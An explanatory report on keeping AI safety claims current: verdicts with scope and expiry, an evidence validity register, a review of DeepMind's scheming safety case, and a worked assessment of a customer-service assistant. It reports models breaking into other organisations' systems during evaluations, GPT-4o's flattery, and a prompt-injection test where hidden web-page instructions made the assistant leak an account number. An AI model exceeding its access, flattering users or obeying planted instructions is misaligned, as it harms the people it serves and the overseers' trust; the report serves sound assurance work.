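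Monitoring also has to cover a developer's own evaluations. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the evaluation lacked protection that customers had. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs, apparently because of OpenAI's incident, and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the records but had not noticed the break-ins until this review.

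Some harms are noticed only after they have affected many people, as GPT-4o's flattery was. The EU Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also start only after an incident has happened, which is too late to protect the first victims.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and seriously harms a user in one of every 100,000, or ten people a day. If 3% of those harmed complain and the developer notices a pattern after 20 complaints, the chatbot will have harmed about 670 people over 67 days before the developer notices. A cautious developer might first release the chatbot to a tenth of its users. But if the developer still waits for 20 complaints, the chatbot will again harm about 670 people first, though over nearly two years. The smaller release helps only if the developer uses it to search more thoroughly for harm, for instance by having staff read a large sample of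 the conversations.

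## Writing a verdict with a scope, an expiry date and withdrawal conditions

Once an assessor knows what evidence exists and what is missing, the last step is to write a conclusion that claims no more than the evidence allows. Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | Current tests cover the deployed version and every condition in the claim, and the result meets a limit set beforehand even at the unfavourable end of its uncertainty |
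| Supported within a narrower scope | The same holds for only some of the conditions, and nothing suggests that the claim is false for the rest |
| Unsupported pending named tests | Evidence is missing, outdated or too imprecise, and the assessor can name the tests that would settle the matter |
| Contradicted | A sound test of the deployed version broke the claim |

People often take a test with no failures as support for a safety claim, even when the result is too imprecise to support it. Srivastava gives an invented example of a customer-support agent that must not pay refunds above a set limit. For a small pilot, the company accepts a failure rate of at most 10% when testers try to force such a refund. None of the testers' 25 attempts succeeds, but the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the result doesn't support the claim that it is at most 10%. The company adds a check that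 doesn't depend on the model, and an independent reviewer then makes 60 attempts, also without success. The highest plausible rate is now 6.0%, which supports the claim for the pilot.

One failure contradicts a claim that something never happens. Test results contradict a claim that failures stay below a certain rate only if even the lowest plausible rate is above that limit. If the developer then says it has fixed the fault, the verdict becomes "unsupported" until someone tests the repaired system.

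An "unsupported" verdict should list each test still needed and the result that would count as a pass. If the verdict is only "further testing is needed", the developer can't know which tests to run or when they have done enough. A verdict that supports only a narrower claim should state its scope in the same sentence as the word "supported", because people will quote that sentence without the rest of the paragraph.

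A favourable verdict also needs an expiry date, which can't be later than the earliest expiry date among the evidence it relies on. Srivastava suggests at most 90 days for the most serious risks and a year for the least serious, but offers these figures only as illustrations. Withdrawal conditions are events that end the verdict early. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving each AI agent's profile a validity period and a machine-readable list of such events, including new access, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that could alter tested behaviour. A program could then check every planned release against the list.

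Someone also has to act when a condition is met. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework that adjusts what an agent is allowed to do when the evidence about that agent changes. Such a framework would be useful for an agent that can move money, though a mistaken trigger could stop legitimate work.

### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case contains many such conclusions, and an update can undermine any of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore treats developing one as an ongoing process. Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for this, the "continuous-evolution pattern". Its main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and the developer supports it with three arguments:

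- Staff followed a formal procedure for making changes and reversing them if necessary.
- The updated system shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks compared with the previous version or another suitable system.
- Continuously measured indicators, such as the rate of harmful replies, stay within limits that the developer declared beforehand.

The developer dates its evidence, links it to earlier versions, and keeps a record of who approved the revised case.

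The second argument needs the stricter test for comparing models, which sets a limit on any decline since the last fully assessed version. The indicators detect only the harms they measure.

Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build on models that a supplier can change without notice. These companies should require notice in their contracts and ask the model a fixed set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes.

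### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause such harm, and concluded from its tests that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

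*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They checked its scope and logic, weighed the test results, mapped ways the model could cause harm, and wrote counter-arguments. They found moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

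The reviewers also challenged the first step, which assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything. The accident weakens DeepMind's assumption because it shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, though it doesn't prove that a saboteur could do the same on purpose.

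Much of what the reviewers found missing belongs in the basic safety claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the system was the model alone or included tools and memory. It also had not specified whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also found no structured hazard log and no estimate of the remaining risk.

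DeepMind limited the case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months but did not tie this limit to measurable criteria. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because abilities such as planning and understanding what others believe make a product more useful and can also help a model scheme. DeepMind's engineers would therefore undermine the safety case by improving the product.

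The reviewers recommend that developers state what would trigger a re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in ability, wider deployment or news of a new threat. They also ask for *validity boundaries*, the model versions, uses and levels of ability beyond which the safety case no longer holds. For example, a developer might write that its case covers one named model without long-term memory, as long as the model fails at least four of five stealth tests.

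The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they weren't sure that DeepMind had used it for one. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing documents may exist. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. These points are fair, but a company that cites such a case to support a release should expect to be held to the stricter standards for deployment.

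### The Evidence Validity Register

Developers also need a way to work out which results a particular change affects. Srivastava's proposed *Evidence Validity Register* has an entry for each piece of evidence behind a claim or a decision. The entry contains:

- the claim, with links to the test and its records;
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and monitoring;
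- the test conditions, the date, the uncertainty and the person responsible;
- a review date and, optionally, a final expiry date;
- the events that would invalidate the evidence, and what reassessment must follow;
- the components it depends on, each labelled critical, relevant or peripheral;
- whether permission to use the system depends on it.

When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The default response depends on both labels:

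| The evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If evidence is marked "review", a person must confirm that it still holds. If it is marked "retest", nobody may use the result for new decisions until someone repeats the test, though it can support an existing approval until a stated deadline. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim. When an approval depends on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", whoever gave the approval must reconsider it.

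*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for software engineering, with four outcomes: "unchanged", "revalidation required", "stale" and "unknown". "Unknown" is a useful addition for companies whose suppliers don't explain their updates.

The default table depends too much on the size of a change. Changing a few words in a prompt would probably count as a patch, so a result that listed the prompt as "relevant" would remain in force. Yet a small rewording can change behaviour greatly, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's hacking exercises. For tests of behaviour, the developer should label the prompt "critical".

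Srivastava's rules don't account for new components, because they consider only declared dependencies and nobody can declare a dependence on a tool that doesn't exist yet. Under a literal reading, adding a web browser would leave every earlier result untouched. The developer can prevent this by declaring the complete list of tools as a component. Srivastava also acknowledges that many patches can add up to a large change, and recommends that each organisation set a cumulative limit.

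Nobody has tried the register in practice. The refund agent is a made-up example, and the only software for the register is a demonstration script that reproduces it. Srivastava also says the cost of maintaining such records at scale is unknown. Declaring dependencies is still worth trying, because it forces the developer to decide what a result relies on before an inconvenient change happens.

### A worked assessment

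An energy company runs a customer-service assistant on a model from an outside supplier. The assistant answers questions about bills and can read the logged-in customer's account. On April 10, evaluators finished testing it for bias and toxic language. In August the company gave the assistant web search, and in October the supplier replaced the model. The company's website still describes the assistant as "tested and safe", and on December 10 an assessor examines that statement.

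The assessor begins by asking what "safe" means. After some discussion, the company settles on four claims:

- The assistant uses toxic language in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies.
- A separate filter stops at least 98% of toxic sentences in English.
- The assistant offers payment plans equally often to customers with different names, to within 3 percentage points.
- It never reveals account details to anyone but the customer.

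The assessor then fills in the inventory:

| Part of the system | Tested version, April 10 | Deployed version, December 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model 3.1 | Model 3.4, since October 12 |
| System prompt | April text | April text plus instructions for web search |
| Tools | Account lookup | Account lookup and, since August 3, web search |
| Safeguards | Filter for toxic replies | Same filter |
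| Computing budget | One attempt per reply | Unknown; the supplier has not answered |

Web search may make the assistant less safe, although the energy company considers it harmless because it only adds information. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini refused 91% of one set of bias prompts without web access, but only 79% and 70% in two set-ups with it. Adding instructions to consider ethical concerns raised the rates with web access only to 83% and 78%. In a separate test of another model, web access improved factual answers, so a company that measured only helpfulness would have seen an improvement. These results justify a new test of the energy company's assistant, but they don't predict how it will behave, because it uses a different model.

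The supplier calls model 3.4 a minor update but won't describe the training behind it, so the assessor treats it as major. Applying the register's default table to the April results gives:

| April result | Declared dependencies | New model | Web search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic language in 3,000 replies | Model and tool list, both critical | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Equal treatment in 500 pairs of messages | Model critical, tool list relevant | Invalid | Retest | Invalid |
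| Filter stopped 990 of 1,000 toxic sentences | Filter critical, tool list relevant | No effect | Retest | Retest |

The filter doesn't use the model, so replacing the model doesn't affect that result. The filter still needs a retest because web pages may contain kinds of abuse that it has never processed.

The coverage table is mostly empty:

| Risk | Single questions in English | Other languages | Long conversations | Replies using web search |
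|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Tested, now outdated | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Unequal treatment | Tested, now outdated | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Wrong advice about bills | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reveals account details | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

On December 10, all four claims are therefore unsupported, and the company removes "tested and safe" from its website. It spends the next week on the tests that are quick to run or concern serious harm.

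Staff replay 3,000 recent messages in English, chosen at random from those that opened a conversation, and find no toxic replies. This puts the rate of toxic replies to such messages below 0.1%. They also give the filter 1,000 toxic sentences, half of them from web pages. The filter stops 992, so it probably misses no more than about 1.4%.

To check the privacy claim, a tester creates 20 web pages containing hidden instructions to search for the customer's account number. The assistant follows the instructions on 2 of the pages and sends a test customer's number to an outside search engine. The company switches off web search that afternoon. This creates another version, so staff replay the 3,000 messages overnight without web search and again find no toxic replies.

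The bias test will take longer because people have to write realistic messages. If the assistant treats the two customers differently in about 5% of pairs, the company needs roughly 480 pairs to have an 80% chance of confirming equal treatment to within 3 percentage points.

| Claim | Verdict on December 17 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops at least 98% of toxic sentences in English | Supported | Expires March 17, or when the filter or the tools change |
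| Toxic language in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies | Supported only for first replies to messages in English, with web search off | Expires March 17, or when the model, prompt, tools or filter changes |
| Payment plans offered equally often | Unsupported pending a test of 480 pairs | Company reports the result by January 15 |
| Never reveals account details | Contradicted for the version with web search | Web search stays off until ordinary software blocks account details from searches and a new test succeeds |

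The privacy claim is unsupported for the version without web search, because nobody has tested that version either. The company needs to test it soon, since the assistant can still read accounts. The company also has no evidence that the assistant gives correct advice about bills, which is what most customers want from it.

The expiry date is a judgement, made because customers' messages will probably change as winter bills arrive and the company will have a fresh sample of them by mid-March. The head of customer service is responsible for withdrawing a verdict. The supplier agrees to give two weeks' notice of any new model.

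The company can now publish an accurate statement:

> As of December 17, our tests support the claim that the assistant uses toxic language in fewer than 1 in 1,000 first replies to messages in English. We have not tested longer conversations or other languages, and we are still testing whether the assistant treats customers equally. We will review this statement by March 17, or sooner if we change the assistant.

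This is less appealing than "tested and safe", but a customer who writes in Polish can see that the result doesn't cover her.

### When records become paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, describes the aircraft's safety case as an example of "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He found that the manufacturer had taken four years to write it and that very few people at the aircraft's base knew it existed. Officials had accepted it during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had no adequate resolution.

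The same could easily happen to records about AI systems. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have never widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. In their survey of benchmarks, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

It is also unclear how well safety cases work in other industries. Sujan (2016), in *Safety Science*, cites criticism that they encourage a "tick-box" approach, and studies suggesting a lack of evidence that they help regulators. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also written a paper critical of safety cases. Wilkinson's review of it argues that North Sea data don't support one of her statements and that her paper doesn't show that safety cases fail. None of this evidence shows that similar records would make AI systems safer.

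Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommends that they be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment play a major part in writing them. He also wants the armed forces or their regulator to write them instead of the manufacturer. By the same reasoning, the energy company should write its own record rather than simply accept one from the model's supplier. Outsiders can then challenge it, as the reviewers did with DeepMind's.

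Existing software can fill in much of the record, including version numbers, dates and test results, leaving people to write the claims, dependencies and verdicts. The energy company's whole record would fit on about three pages.

There are several signs that such a record has become paperwork:

- The staff who run the system don't know where the record is.
- They classify nearly every change as a patch.
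- They renew expiry dates without looking at any new evidence.
- After a year of changes, nobody can name a decision that the record altered.

The last sign resembles one of Srivastava's untested hypotheses, which is that teams can complete a record at acceptable cost and that doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard. A single record that changes nothing is weak evidence of a problem, because the system may have been fine, but a dozen in a row would be more worrying.

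A company can also run a drill in which a manager swaps the model in a test copy of the assistant, tells nobody, and waits to see whether anyone marks the old results invalid. If two drills go unnoticed, the company should stop using the register to decide which results to keep, and repeat all its tests after every change until it has fixed the process.
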